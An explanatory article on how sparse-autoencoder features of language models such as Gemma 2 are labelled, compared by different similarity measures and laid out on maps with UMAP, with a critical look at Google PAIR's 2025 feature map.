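# Global feature maps of language models: laying out and clustering the features of a sparse autoencoder

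## What a feature map is and how one is made

A global feature map is a scatter plot of what a language model represents internally, usually at one of its layers. Each point stands for a feature, which is a pattern in the model's activity that a second, smaller network has learned to detect. A feature might appear when the model processes Arabic script or references to court cases, for example. Mapmakers try to place related features close together, then colour the points by group and name each group. They make these maps mostly because a single layer can yield thousands or millions of features, too many for anyone to go through one at a time.

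In October 2025, Google's PAIR (People + AI Research) group published a map of this kind in an interactive article, *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025). The map lays out 16,384 features on a plane. They come from Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its open Gemma 2 models. Colours mark the groups that hierarchical clustering found, and a language model named the groups. Readers can hover over a point to read its description, or search for a feature.

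### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes every token through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for the token, called the activation. This list is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly uses two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose activations have 512 and 1,024 numbers.

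Reading an activation one number at a time works badly, because a single number can respond to several unrelated things. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2023) describes a one-layer language model in which one neuron (one number in the list) responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that the model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all perpendicular. A space of 512 dimensions has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for vastly more that are almost perpendicular. When one feature is active, it also produces a faint signal along the directions of the others. This interference stays small as long as few features are active at once, which is usually the case in text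 because most subjects are absent from most sentences. In the Anthropic study, for example, Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens.

Bricken and colleagues leave open whether such features are the model's true components or a convenient description after the fact. They lean slightly towards the first view because a second model, trained from a different random start, yielded many closely matching features.

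### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a large stock, it should be possible to recover the stock from enough examples. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that attempts this. Researchers run the language model over a great deal of text, save the activations from one layer, and train the autoencoder to rebuild each activation x in the form

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

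The vector b is a constant offset. Each dᵢ is a decoder vector, the direction that feature i adds to the activation, and fᵢ(x) is a non-negative number that measures how strongly feature i fires on the token. The features together form the dictionary, and the number of features is its width. The width is usually much larger than the dimension of the activation. Bricken and colleagues used up to 131,072 features for 512 neurons.

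The encoder is the half of the network that computes the firing strengths. In the Anthropic version of 2023 it has the form

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)ᵢ

The encoder computes the firing strength of feature i by subtracting the offset from the activation, taking a weighted sum of the result with weights Wₑ specific to that feature, adding a constant, and replacing any negative value with zero. This last operation, called ReLU, allows most features to be exactly zero on most tokens. The Gemma Scope dictionaries use a variant, JumpReLU, which also sets a feature to zero when its value falls below a threshold specific to that feature. The decoder multiplies each decoder vector by its feature's firing strength and adds everything up.

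Training adjusts all the weights to make a loss as small as possible. The loss has two terms:

loss = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The first term is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. With that term alone the network could spread every activation over thousands of features and nobody would be the wiser. The second term puts a price on firing, so that a reconstruction from a few features beats an equally good one that takes more firing in total, and the constant λ sets how high the price is. There is a loophole, since the network could make the firing strengths tiny and the decoder vectors very long. Bricken and colleagues closed it by holding every decoder vector at length one. Their successors at Anthropic, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, instead multiplied each firing strength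 in the penalty by the length of its decoder vector.

So each feature has two parts, a rule for when it fires and a direction that it adds, and both can be tested. In the one-layer model, 81% of the tokens on which the clearest Arabic-script feature fires are Arabic script, as are 98% of those on which it fires strongly. When the researchers subtracted the feature's contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. Templeton and colleagues instead held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, at ten times its highest normal value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

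A feature's encoder weights and its decoder vector can point in different directions. Cunningham and colleagues prevented this by using one set of weights for both. Neel Nanda let them differ when he replicated the Anthropic result on another one-layer model, and found a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between the two. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, so 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees. Anyone who wants to lay features out by their weights therefore has to choose first between the encoder weights and the decoder vectors.

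A dictionary never rebuilds activations perfectly. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, gives figures for one Gemma Scope dictionary of 16,384 features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B on its page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*. The model's prediction loss is 2.94 in normal operation, 3.05 when the reconstruction replaces the true activation, and 12.44 when the activation is removed. That is a good result, but whatever the reconstruction misses has no point on any map. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in a dictionary of about 34 million features.

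### Labels, and features that never fire

The features in a trained dictionary are numbered but not named. To label a feature, researchers collect the texts on which it fires most and ask a language model what they have in common. Hussein and colleagues describe this procedure, which is now standard.

Labels vary a lot in quality. Cunningham and colleagues tested them by having a language model use only a feature's label to predict where the feature would fire in other texts, then correlating the predictions with the actual activations. They reported scores for the first five features of one dictionary, whose order is arbitrary, so the examples were not picked for their high scores. The label for a feature that fires on the letter "W" and words beginning with it scored 0.55. A label about legal terms and court cases scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11,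 which makes it useless for predicting where that feature fires. A label based only on the strongest examples can also make a feature seem more specific than it is. Bricken and colleagues point out that many neurons seem to have a single meaning until one looks at the texts where they fire weakly.

Different labelling models also produce different labels for the same feature. For one feature in layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia shows labels from three models: "references to pairs or groups in various contexts", "pair" or "pairs", and "pair of". The first describes a concept and the other two describe words, and a reader of a map would probably interpret the feature differently depending on the label.

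Traces of the labelling method can get into the labels too. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) had a language model label 36,864 features from example texts in which double angle brackets marked the firing token. Some labels mention double angle brackets as though they were part of the original text, most likely because of the prompt. Their map uses the labels to position the points as well as to caption them, so these errors can also affect the layout.

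Some features are dead, meaning that they never fire, at least on the sample the researchers checked. In the one-layer model's main dictionary of 4,096 features, 168 never fired on 100 million tokens. Another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million and behaved oddly in other ways. Bricken and colleagues left both groups out of their analysis. The share of dead features can grow with the width of the dictionary. In the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, it was roughly 2%, 35% and 65%, so the largest had only about 12 million live features. A dead feature still has a decoder vector, so a layout program will place it on the plane like any other, but it has no texts to base a label on. A mapmaker has to decide whether to drop these points, since a map that keeps them will show more features than the model's text ever activates.

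### From dictionary to picture

The first step is to get a dictionary. Training dictionaries at scale takes a lot of computing power. *Gemma Scope* (2024), the technical paper behind Google DeepMind's collection of more than 400 autoencoders, reports that the project used more than 20% of the computing power that went into training GPT-3. The autoencoders have over 30 million features in total, many of which probably overlap. The collection is free to download, so a mapmaker can now start from a finished dictionary and then get labels for its features.

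The third step is to choose a vector for each feature, which determines what closeness on the map can mean. Bricken and colleagues used the feature's decoder vector, a list of 512 numbers. Marcílio-Jr and Eler used an embedding of the feature's label, produced by a separate embedding model, a network that turns text into a vector. A record of the tokens on which the feature fires could also serve as the vector. Two features with similar decoder vectors push the language model's activation in similar directions, whereas two features with similar label embeddings have similar descriptions, as measured by the embedding model.

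The next step is to lay out the vectors, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, in two dimensions. Nearly every map of this kind uses UMAP, an algorithm that finds each vector's nearest neighbours and searches for two-dimensional positions that keep those neighbours together. Bricken and colleagues reported using 15 neighbours per point, cosine similarity to measure closeness, and a minimum distance of 0.05, which controls how tightly points may pack.

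Clustering is a separate computation and doesn't have to use the features' positions on the map. The Anthropic group reduced the decoder vectors a second time, to ten dimensions, and clustered the results with an algorithm called HDBSCAN. Colours and positions therefore come from different reductions of the same data, so features of the same colour can appear far apart on the map. The PAIR map uses hierarchical clustering, which arranges the features in a tree of groups within groups. The mapmaker has to choose which level of the tree to use as the clusters.

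The last steps are naming the groups of features and drawing the map. Marcílio-Jr and Eler assigned their broad categories by hand. Hussein and colleagues used a language model to name their clusters, presumably from the labels of the features in each one. If so, each name is a summary of other summaries, because one model condensed a handful of texts into a label for each feature, and then a model condensed many labels into the short phrase that viewers see first.

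Hussein and colleagues do not state in the text of their article which vectors they laid out for the PAIR map, which UMAP settings they used, what rule the clustering used to merge groups, or how many clusters there were. They also do not mention dead features, but their feature count of 16,384 is the full width of a dictionary, which suggests that they removed none.

Hussein and colleagues also don't say which dictionary they mapped, and they write as if Gemma Scope had only one set of features. Google's *Gemma Scope* lists dictionaries of exactly this width for all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, at three sites within each layer. That makes at least 204 candidates, not counting versions that differ only in how many features fire on a typical token. The article ends with an embedded Neuronpedia demo, which according to Google runs on layer 20 of the 2B model, so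 the map may well show the dictionary used in the demo. Hussein and colleagues don't confirm this, and a map of layer 5 could look quite different from a map of layer 20.

The most serious of these gaps is the lack of information about which vectors the map uses. If it uses decoder vectors, its regions may reflect structure in Gemma. But if it uses embeddings of the feature labels, a tight region of cookery features might show only that the embedding model gives similar vectors to labels about cooking.

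### Other maps

The PAIR map is one of a few similar projects. In October 2023 Bricken and colleagues plotted 4,096 features of their one-layer model on a plane, together with the 512 features of a smaller dictionary for the same model. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues published an interactive UMAP for Claude 3 Sonnet, in which a reader can explore the neighbourhood of a chosen feature. Goodfire released a map of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B in December 2024. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) reported that many features for formatting tokens and stock phrases of chat data formed isolated points or small clusters away from the main mass. PAIR's map came in October 2025. A month later Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, placed a UMAP view beside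 a second kind of diagram, partly because they think UMAP often produces misleading neighbourhoods. Concept Explorer, which Marcílio-Jr and Eler presented in March 2026 for the small model SmolLM2, first shows a few landmark features and reveals nearby ones on request.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a new collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models. Its sparse autoencoders still have an encoder and a decoder, so every step described here would apply to them unchanged.

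### Two conclusions that people draw

The regions on a feature map may reflect structure in the model, but they also depend on the choice of vectors, the layout settings and the level at which the tree is cut. Any of these choices could just as easily create a region as reveal one. Hussein and colleagues present their map as an answer to which features the model uses and how they cluster. Earlier work gives this some support. In the neighbourhoods that Templeton and colleagues inspected, features with similar decoder vectors tended to have related meanings, and the relation grew looser with distance.

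Hussein and colleagues also note that a large number of the features are about programming, which they think likely reflects the training data. Checking this would require comparing the number of features on a subject with the amount of text on it. It would also require specifying which training data is meant, because the language model learned from one body of text and the autoencoder from activations that may have come from another.

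## What it means for two features to be close

Every feature map starts from a measure of how close two features are. One can compare the features' decoder vectors, count how often the features fire together, compare their effects on the model's predictions, or compare their labels. These measures would probably give similar results for an easy pair, such as two features for Arabic script, but they can give contradictory results for harder pairs. Whether two such features end up as neighbours on the map then depends on which measure is used.

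### Similarity of decoder vectors

The usual choice is the cosine of the angle between the two decoder vectors:

cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) = dᵢ · dⱼ / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖dⱼ‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom divides out their lengths, so the result depends only on their directions. It can be negative, down to −1 for opposite directions.

An activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers. The cosine between two random directions in a space of that size averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√2304, or about 0.02. Two random directions would therefore almost never have a cosine as high as 0.3, even though that corresponds to a wide angle of 73 degrees. Real decoder vectors favour some directions over others, so the typical cosine between features drawn at random from the same dictionary is a fairer baseline.

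*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to match features between layers, partly because it needs only the autoencoder's weights, whereas correlations between firing patterns require a lot of text.

Comparing encoder weights would take just as little compute. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue for using decoder vectors to find duplicate features, because the decoder vector determines what a feature contributes, while the firing strength determines only how much. The choice may matter little for most features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) matched each Gemma Scope feature to one from another dictionary, once by decoder vector and once by encoder weights. Most features with a close match by one method also had a close match by the other, but for a smaller group the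 two methods gave different matches.

Decoder cosine does not measure whether two features are active on the same tokens or whether one affects the other, as Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*. In an extreme case, a feature can have a sensible decoder vector and almost never fire. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains how this can happen in autoencoders that keep only the few strongest features on each token. Training can put a decoder vector in the right place while the encoder nearly always ranks some other feature higher.

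### Firing together

Co-firing compares when features fire and ignores their directions. A researcher runs the model over many texts, cuts the texts into blocks and notes which features fire in each block. Every pair of features then has four counts: n₁₁ blocks in which both fire, n₁₀ in which only the first fires, n₀₁ in which only the second fires, and n₀₀ in which neither does.

There are several ways to turn these counts into one number. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, a study from MIT that compares co-firing with the geometry of decoder vectors, use five:

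Jaccard = n₁₁ / (n₁₁ + n₁₀ + n₀₁)

Dice = 2n₁₁ / (2n₁₁ + n₁₀ + n₀₁)

Overlap = n₁₁ / (n₁₁ + the smaller of n₁₀ and n₀₁)

Simple matching = (n₁₁ + n₀₀) / (n₁₁ + n₁₀ + n₀₁ + n₀₀)

Phi = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √[(n₁₁ + n₁₀)(n₀₁ + n₀₀)(n₁₁ + n₀₁)(n₁₀ + n₀₀)]

Jaccard is the share of blocks in which both features fire, among the blocks in which at least one does. Dice is a rescaled Jaccard and always ranks pairs in the same order. Overlap is the share of the rarer feature's blocks in which the other feature also fires. Simple matching is the share of all blocks in which both features fire or neither does. Phi is the ordinary correlation between the two features' records of zeros and ones, and it equals zero when they fire together exactly as often as they would by chance.

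An invented example with 10,000 blocks and three pairs of features illustrates the differences. In the first pair, each feature fires in 100 blocks, and both fire in 50 of the same blocks. In the second, each fires in 100 blocks, but they never fire in the same one. In the third, a narrow feature fires in 50 blocks, all of which are among the 1,000 where a broad feature fires, as might happen with a sourdough feature and a cookery feature.

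| Coefficient | Half shared (100 and 100, 50 together) | Never together (100 and 100, 0 together) | Nested (50 inside 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0.33 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Dice | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Overlap | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Simple matching | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Phi | 0.49 | −0.01 | 0.21 |

Simple matching is nearly useless here. It gives 0.98 to two features that never fire together, because both are inactive in 9,800 of the 10,000 blocks. Sparse features are inactive in nearly all blocks, so nearly every pair will score close to 1. Worse, the nested pair scores lower than the pair that never fires together.

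The other coefficients also differ widely for the nested pair, with an overlap of 1 and a Jaccard of 0.05. Both values are defensible, since the narrow topic lies entirely within the broad one but makes up only a twentieth of it. A map that places sourdough inside cookery needs something like overlap. However, overlap is misleading when one feature fires almost everywhere. If a feature fires in 9,000 of the 10,000 blocks, an unrelated feature that fires in 50 will share about 45 of them by chance, for an overlap of 0.9. Phi is zero for that pair, as it should be. But phi cannot reach 1 when two features differ in frequency. For features that fire in 50 and 1,000 blocks, its maximum is 0.21. A map built on phi will therefore tend to group features of similar frequency and separate broad features from the narrow ones they contain.

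The size of a block matters as much as the formula. Bricken and colleagues describe two features for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. One fires mostly on tokens made of letters and the other on tokens made of digits. The two should seldom fire on the same token, but in longer blocks they should fire together almost whenever base64 appears.

Li and colleagues use blocks of 256 tokens and count a feature as firing only if its strength exceeds 1. They take at most four blocks from each of 50,000 documents, or at most 51 million tokens in total. A feature that fires on one token in a million would fire about 50 times in a sample of that size, so its coefficients would be noisy. Two features could also look unrelated because the sample had few documents on the subject they share.

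### Similar effects on predictions

A language model's last step scores every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities for the next token. When a feature fires, it raises some logits and lowers others. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a list of logit weights, one per token, approximates this effect. The correlation between two features' lists measures how similar their effects are. The lists for the two base64 features largely agree, except that the digit feature has much lower weights for further digits.

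This measure does not capture when a feature fires. It also treats every token as unrelated to every other, so a feature that promotes "car" and one that promotes "automobile" may look unconnected. The scores in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) might help with this second problem, although they apply to one feature at a time. They compare the tokens that a feature promotes most, using the cosine between the tokens' embeddings for meaning and the number of character changes between them for spelling. Extending these scores to pairs of features would require deciding whether the map should follow meaning or spelling.

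In a model with many layers, later layers transform a feature's contribution before it reaches the output, so logit weights computed directly from the decoder vector miss part of the feature's effect. Ablation, which means removing the feature and measuring how the predictions change, would include that part. Bricken and colleagues considered ablating every feature on every data point, but decided it would take too much computation even for a one-layer model.

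### Similar labels

The fourth measure is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two features' labels. It uses no information from the language model beyond what the labels contain. It is convenient, though, because the layout will tend to match the captions, so viewers will easily see how neighbouring points are related.

### Pairs on which the measures disagree

Bricken and colleagues could not use decoder cosine to match features between the dictionaries of their two one-layer models, because the numbers in one model's activations don't correspond to those in the other's. They compared the features' firing and effects instead. For each feature in one dictionary, they found the feature in the other whose firing strengths over the same texts correlated best with its own. The median of these correlations was 0.72.

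One pair of features had a firing correlation of 0.98 but a negative logit-weight correlation. Both features fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations such as "pone.0082392", and both predict the full stop that follows. The full stop is the only token with a high logit weight in both models. All the other weights are small and seem to be interference from other features. The correlation counts every vocabulary token equally, so thousands of irrelevant weights affected it more than the one that mattered. The mismatch is milder for the two models' Arabic-script features, which have a firing correlation of 0.91 and a logit-weight correlation of 0.23.

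To correct for this, the researchers multiplied a feature's firing strength on each token by the feature's logit weight for the token that came next, which emphasizes predictions about tokens that actually occur in the text. Similarity on this new measure closely matched similarity of firing. The negative correlation therefore came from a flaw in the first measure of effect, and the two features do the same job. A map based on raw logit weights could place two copies of one feature far apart.

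Another problem is that features for words with opposite meanings can be close by some measures and not by others. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for "northern" and another for "southern". They would not fire on the same token but would often fire in the same block, since a text that mentions northern Italy is likely to mention southern Italy too. Their effects should be similar, because both words come before the same kinds of noun. Their labels might differ by a single word, and an embedding model would probably place the labels close together.

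The decoder cosine is harder to guess. Imagine that both vectors contain a shared part of length s, for compass directions in general, and a part of length o at right angles to it, which points one way for "northern" and the opposite way for "southern". The cosine is then

(s² − o²) / (s² + o²)

If the part two features share is twice as long as the part on which they are opposed, their cosine is 0.6 and they look closely related. If the two parts are equally long, the cosine is 0, the same as for two features with nothing in common. A layout that shows only distance can't distinguish these situations, or show whether two neighbours mean the same thing or opposite things.

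Conversely, two features can have similar labels but little else in common. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from layer 15 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Neuronpedia's default label for one feature is "Technical terms related to web development and design", and for another it is "Technical terms related to databases and software development". A map of the default labels would probably put the two side by side, but their decoder vectors are far apart. A model trained by He and colleagues wrote more specific labels, which describe the first feature as responding to HTML and CSS elements and the second to code that fills and updates databases.

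### What a map of label embeddings shows

The regions in a map of label embeddings depend on two additional models. The labelling model determines which aspect of a feature the label describes, and the embedding model determines which labels count as similar.

Labelling models can describe the same feature differently, so changing the labelling model can move a feature far across the map. He and colleagues describe a Llama feature that GPT-5 labelled as third-person verbs ending in "-s". A test text full of such verbs did not activate it, but film titles containing the word "Hates" activated it strongly. A label about verbs would put this feature in a grammar region, and a label about film titles would put it in a cinema region, even if the language model stayed the same.

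He and colleagues chose these examples to show the strengths of their own labelling method, but they also measured accuracy more broadly. They had a language model write texts from a label alone and checked how often the texts made the feature fire. For two layers of Gemma 2 9B, with Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 features, Neuronpedia's default labels from GPT-4o-mini scored 21% and 28%. Labels from GPT-5 scored 39% and 49%, those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40% and 49%, and those from the researchers' own method scored 46% and 54.5%.

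A label can be true but too vague to produce the right text, so these figures do not mean that most labels are false. For example, Neuronpedia labels another Gemma feature as coding syntax and web development, and a text written from that label did not activate it. A more specific label mentions the programming language Dart, and a text about Dart activated the feature strongly. A map of the vague labels would still place this feature among the programming features, so the broad regions of such a map may be more trustworthy than its close neighbourhoods.

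An average over features also doesn't show which features have weak labels. Zhang and Wang examined hundreds of dictionaries, weighting features by their share of the total firing strength on each input. The features with the largest shares tend to be harder to interpret and more likely to have near-duplicates by decoder vector. A map usually draws these features as dots of the same size as the rest, although the ten that fire most often supply a median of 7.8% of the firing strength.

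He and colleagues also compared label similarity with decoder similarity on 2,000 features from the same Llama layer. They embedded the labels and calculated how often features with distant decoder vectors had similar ones. The rate was 15.9% for the default labels, 6.7% for Claude's and 3.7% for those from their own method. The features and the embedding model were the same each time, so the labelling model alone accounts for the fourfold difference. A low rate doesn't prove that the labels are good, though, because the test assumes that features with distant decoder vectors should have different descriptions, and "northern" and "southern" might be an exception.

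The average similarity between the labels of distant features was 0.475 for the default labels and still 0.383 for the best ones. Unrelated decoder vectors have cosines around zero, but the embeddings of unrelated labels seem to have much higher ones. Some of this similarity may come from phrasing, since labels often start with the same phrases, such as "references to" or "terms related to". The labelling prompt can also contribute. On the map by Marcílio-Jr and Eler, for example, many of the features whose labels mention double angle brackets ended up in one group called "Markers", though they may have nothing in common inside SmolLM2.

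### How far the measures agree

Similarity between decoder vectors agrees to some extent with similarity between labels. In *Position*, a paper on whether repeated training runs find the same features, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) trained two dictionaries on the same small model and paired their features by decoder cosine. GPT-4.1 labelled the features in a set of example pairs and rated how similar the two labels in each pair were. Pairs with a high cosine often had nearly identical labels. In one pair with a low cosine, one feature responded to mathematical symbols in LaTeX and the other to code in Go or Rust. This evidence is limited because the examples were selected and the same model wrote and rated the labels. The paired features also came from different dictionaries, whereas neighbours on a map come from the same one.

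Decoder cosine is a less complete guide to which features affect each other. Droste and colleagues looked for groups of three features in Pythia-160M: one present before a layer, one in the update added by part of the layer, and one present afterwards. They removed the update feature and counted the effect as strong if the last feature changed by at least two of its standard deviations. In 88% of the 38,125 groups with a strong effect, the last feature had a decoder cosine below 0.7 with each of the other two.

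A high cosine between the update feature and the last feature still made a causal link much more likely, though a low one did not rule it out. When the cosine was at least 0.7, 70% of the groups showed a strong effect, compared with 14.5% of all groups. The result was weaker in Gemma 3 4B, where 54% of the strong effects fell below the threshold and the researchers tested only their 30,000 most promising candidates. These experiments concern influence between layers, and a feature can influence another without resembling it. They are evidence against using distance on a map to judge how features interact, but they do not settle whether nearby features have similar meanings.

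A reader could partly make up for the missing information about the PAIR map's vectors by comparing the map with Neuronpedia, which lists, for each Gemma Scope feature, the features in the same dictionary with the highest cosine similarity. If Hussein and colleagues laid out decoder vectors, these features should mostly appear near one another on the map. If they are scattered, and neighbours on the map share wording in their labels, the map is more likely based on label embeddings. The reader would first have to match some of the map's labels to a particular layer of Gemma 2, because the comparison only works with the right dictionary.

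## How UMAP places features on a plane

Any measure of closeness gives one number for every pair of features, or about 134 million numbers for 16,384 features. No arrangement of points on a plane can match them all. UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) uses only the numbers for near neighbours. *UMAP* (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) describes an algorithm that first links neighbouring features, then looks for positions for them on the plane.

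### Linking features to their neighbours

UMAP takes a vector for each feature, a distance d, and a number of neighbours k (`n_neighbors` in the software). With decoder vectors, the distance is usually one minus the cosine similarity. UMAP finds the k nearest features to each feature using a fast approximate search. The search can miss a few of them, which McInnes and colleagues consider acceptable because flattening the data causes errors anyway.

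Bricken and colleagues set k to 15. For 16,384 features, that gives at most 245,760 links, or less than 0.2% of all pairs. UMAP ignores the distances between all other pairs. It therefore treats a feature's sixteenth-nearest neighbour the same as a feature that points in the opposite direction, unless that neighbour has the original feature among its own 15 nearest neighbours.

Each link in a feature's list then gets a weight:

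w = exp(−max(0, d − ρ) / σ)

Here ρ is the distance to the feature's nearest neighbour, so the link to that neighbour always has weight 1. UMAP adjusts the scale σ separately for each feature until the weights in the list add up to log₂(k), a total that McInnes and colleagues chose by experiment.

In an invented example with k = 3, each feature's weights must add up to log₂(3), or about 1.585. Feature A has three fairly close neighbours, while feature B is nearly isolated.

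| | Nearest | Second | Third | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances from A | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.057 |
| Weights for A | 1 | 0.41 | 0.17 | |
| Distances from B | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.023 |
| Weights for B | 1 | 0.41 | 0.17 | |

Subtracting ρ leaves 0, 0.05 and 0.10 for A, and 0, 0.02 and 0.04 for B. In both lists the third number is twice the second, so if the second weight is x, the third is x². These two weights must add up to 0.585, so x = 0.41 and x² = 0.17. If the distances were less evenly spaced, the weights of A and B would differ a little, but the nearest neighbour would still get 1 and the total would still be 1.585.

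In the original space, A is much closer to its neighbours, with cosines of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, than B is to its own, with cosines of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.06. Among 16,383 random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the one closest to a given feature would typically have a cosine of about 0.08 with it, so B's neighbours are hardly closer than random directions would be. UMAP still connects B to its neighbours as strongly as it connects A to its own. It does the same for a dead feature, so that feature's neighbours on the map may mean nothing.

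UMAP deliberately evens out differences in density. McInnes and colleagues assume that the data lie on a manifold, a curved surface that may have many dimensions, and are spread evenly over it. Where points look sparse, the algorithm therefore treats the distances between them as shorter. The assumption is convenient for the features of a sparse autoencoder, but training one does not guarantee that it holds.

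The links so far run one way. A may list feature C even though C has closer neighbours and doesn't list A. UMAP merges the weights a and b from the two sides into a single weight:

a + b − ab

If each weight is read as the probability that a link exists, the merged weight is the probability that at least one of the two links exists. Two weights of 0.41 merge into 0.66, a weight of 0.41 with no weight on the other side stays at 0.41, and a weight of 1 stays at 1 whatever the other weight is. A sparse group whose members list one another therefore ends up with the same weights as a tight group with the same pattern of spacing. If none of B's neighbours lists it in return, B has slightly weaker links overall than A, but its link to its nearest neighbour keeps the full weight of 1.

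### Finding positions

The second stage needs a measure of how close two dots are on the plane. For dots at distance r, UMAP uses the curve

v = 1 / (1 + a r²ᵇ)

which is 1 when the dots coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. (The a and b here are constants for the whole map and have nothing to do with the two weights above.) The program picks them to imitate a target curve, which stays at 1 up to a distance called min_dist and then decays exponentially. With the 0.05 that Bricken and colleagues used, the target has fallen to 0.37 at a distance of 1.05.

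A good layout gives a high v to pairs with a high weight w and a low v to the rest. The loss that measures this is the cross-entropy between the two sets of numbers. Without the terms that depend only on w, which no layout can change, it is

loss = −Σ [w log v + (1 − w) log(1 − v)]

with the sum running over all pairs of features. The term with w penalizes distance between linked features, and the term with 1 − w penalizes closeness between unlinked ones. Setting a and b to 1 makes the arithmetic simple. A pair with weight 1 then costs 0.69 at distance 1, 1.61 at distance 2 and 4.62 at distance 10. A pair with weight 0 costs 0.69, 0.22 and 0.01 at the same distances. Linked features thus keep pulling on each other at any range, whereas unlinked features stop mattering to each other once they are a few units apart.

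UMAP lowers the loss in many small steps. In each round it goes through the links, picks each with a probability equal to its weight, and moves the two dots joined by each picked link a little closer together. Pushing every unlinked pair apart would mean handling about 134 million pairs per round, so UMAP uses a shortcut called negative sampling. After each pull, it chooses a few dots at random and pushes one end of the link away from them. The steps get smaller until the dots settle.

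The shortcut also makes the pushing much weaker than the formula implies. With five pushes per pull, a typical feature in a map of this size gets a few dozen pushes in a round, while the formula has a term for every one of the other 16,383 features. Even if there were a proof that a layout minimizes the loss, it would therefore not apply to the plotted layout. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021), a mathematical study of the algorithm, offers no guarantee that UMAP's layouts are faithful and advises testing experimentally whatever a plot suggests.

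### The starting layout

UMAP normally sets the dots' initial positions with a spectral layout, which computes coordinates from the whole graph of links using the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the link weights. Strongly linked parts of the graph therefore start out near each other. The pulls and pushes then adjust the details of the arrangement.

The starting layout strongly affects the broad arrangement, as Kobak and Linderman showed in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP* (2021). They ran UMAP with its default settings on 7,000 points sampled from a circle with a little noise. It reproduced the circle when it started from a spectral layout, but produced a tangled shape with several breaks when it started from random positions.

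Kobak and Linderman were responding to biologists who had argued that UMAP preserves large-scale structure better than t-SNE, an older algorithm that also pulls similar points together. The biologists' comparison had started UMAP from a spectral layout and t-SNE from random positions. Kobak and Linderman repeated it on the same three datasets, of 320,000 to 820,000 cells, running each algorithm once from random positions and once from an informative layout. For t-SNE, the informative layout came from principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the data onto the directions in which they vary most. For each dataset, the table gives one correlation for how well distances on the plane match the original distances and another for how well the layout of a subsample matches the layout of the full data.

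| Algorithm and start | Match with original distances | Match between subsample and full layout |
|---|---|---|
| UMAP, spectral | 0.70, 0.57, 0.30 | 0.94, 0.98, 0.49 |
| UMAP, random | 0.41, 0.38, 0.14 | 0.24, 0.21, 0.22 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.59, 0.66, 0.28 | 0.95, 0.98, 0.92 |
| t-SNE, random | 0.32, 0.36, 0.18 | 0.29, 0.33, 0.06 |

The starting layout made more difference than the choice of algorithm. The second dataset also shows that getting the same map twice is weak evidence that the map is accurate, because rerunning UMAP from the same kind of start may reproduce the same distortions. With the spectral start, UMAP reproduced its layout almost perfectly, at 0.98, but the distances in that layout had a correlation of only 0.57 with the real ones.

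### What the two settings do

A small n_neighbors brings out fine detail, while a large one brings out broad structure. The effect on a feature map depends on how many features a topic has. Suppose a dictionary has eight features about chess. With 15 neighbours, each chess feature is linked to at most seven others about chess and at least eight about something else, perhaps other games, which tie the chess features to a larger region. With five neighbours, the same eight features can be linked only to each other and may form a separate island.

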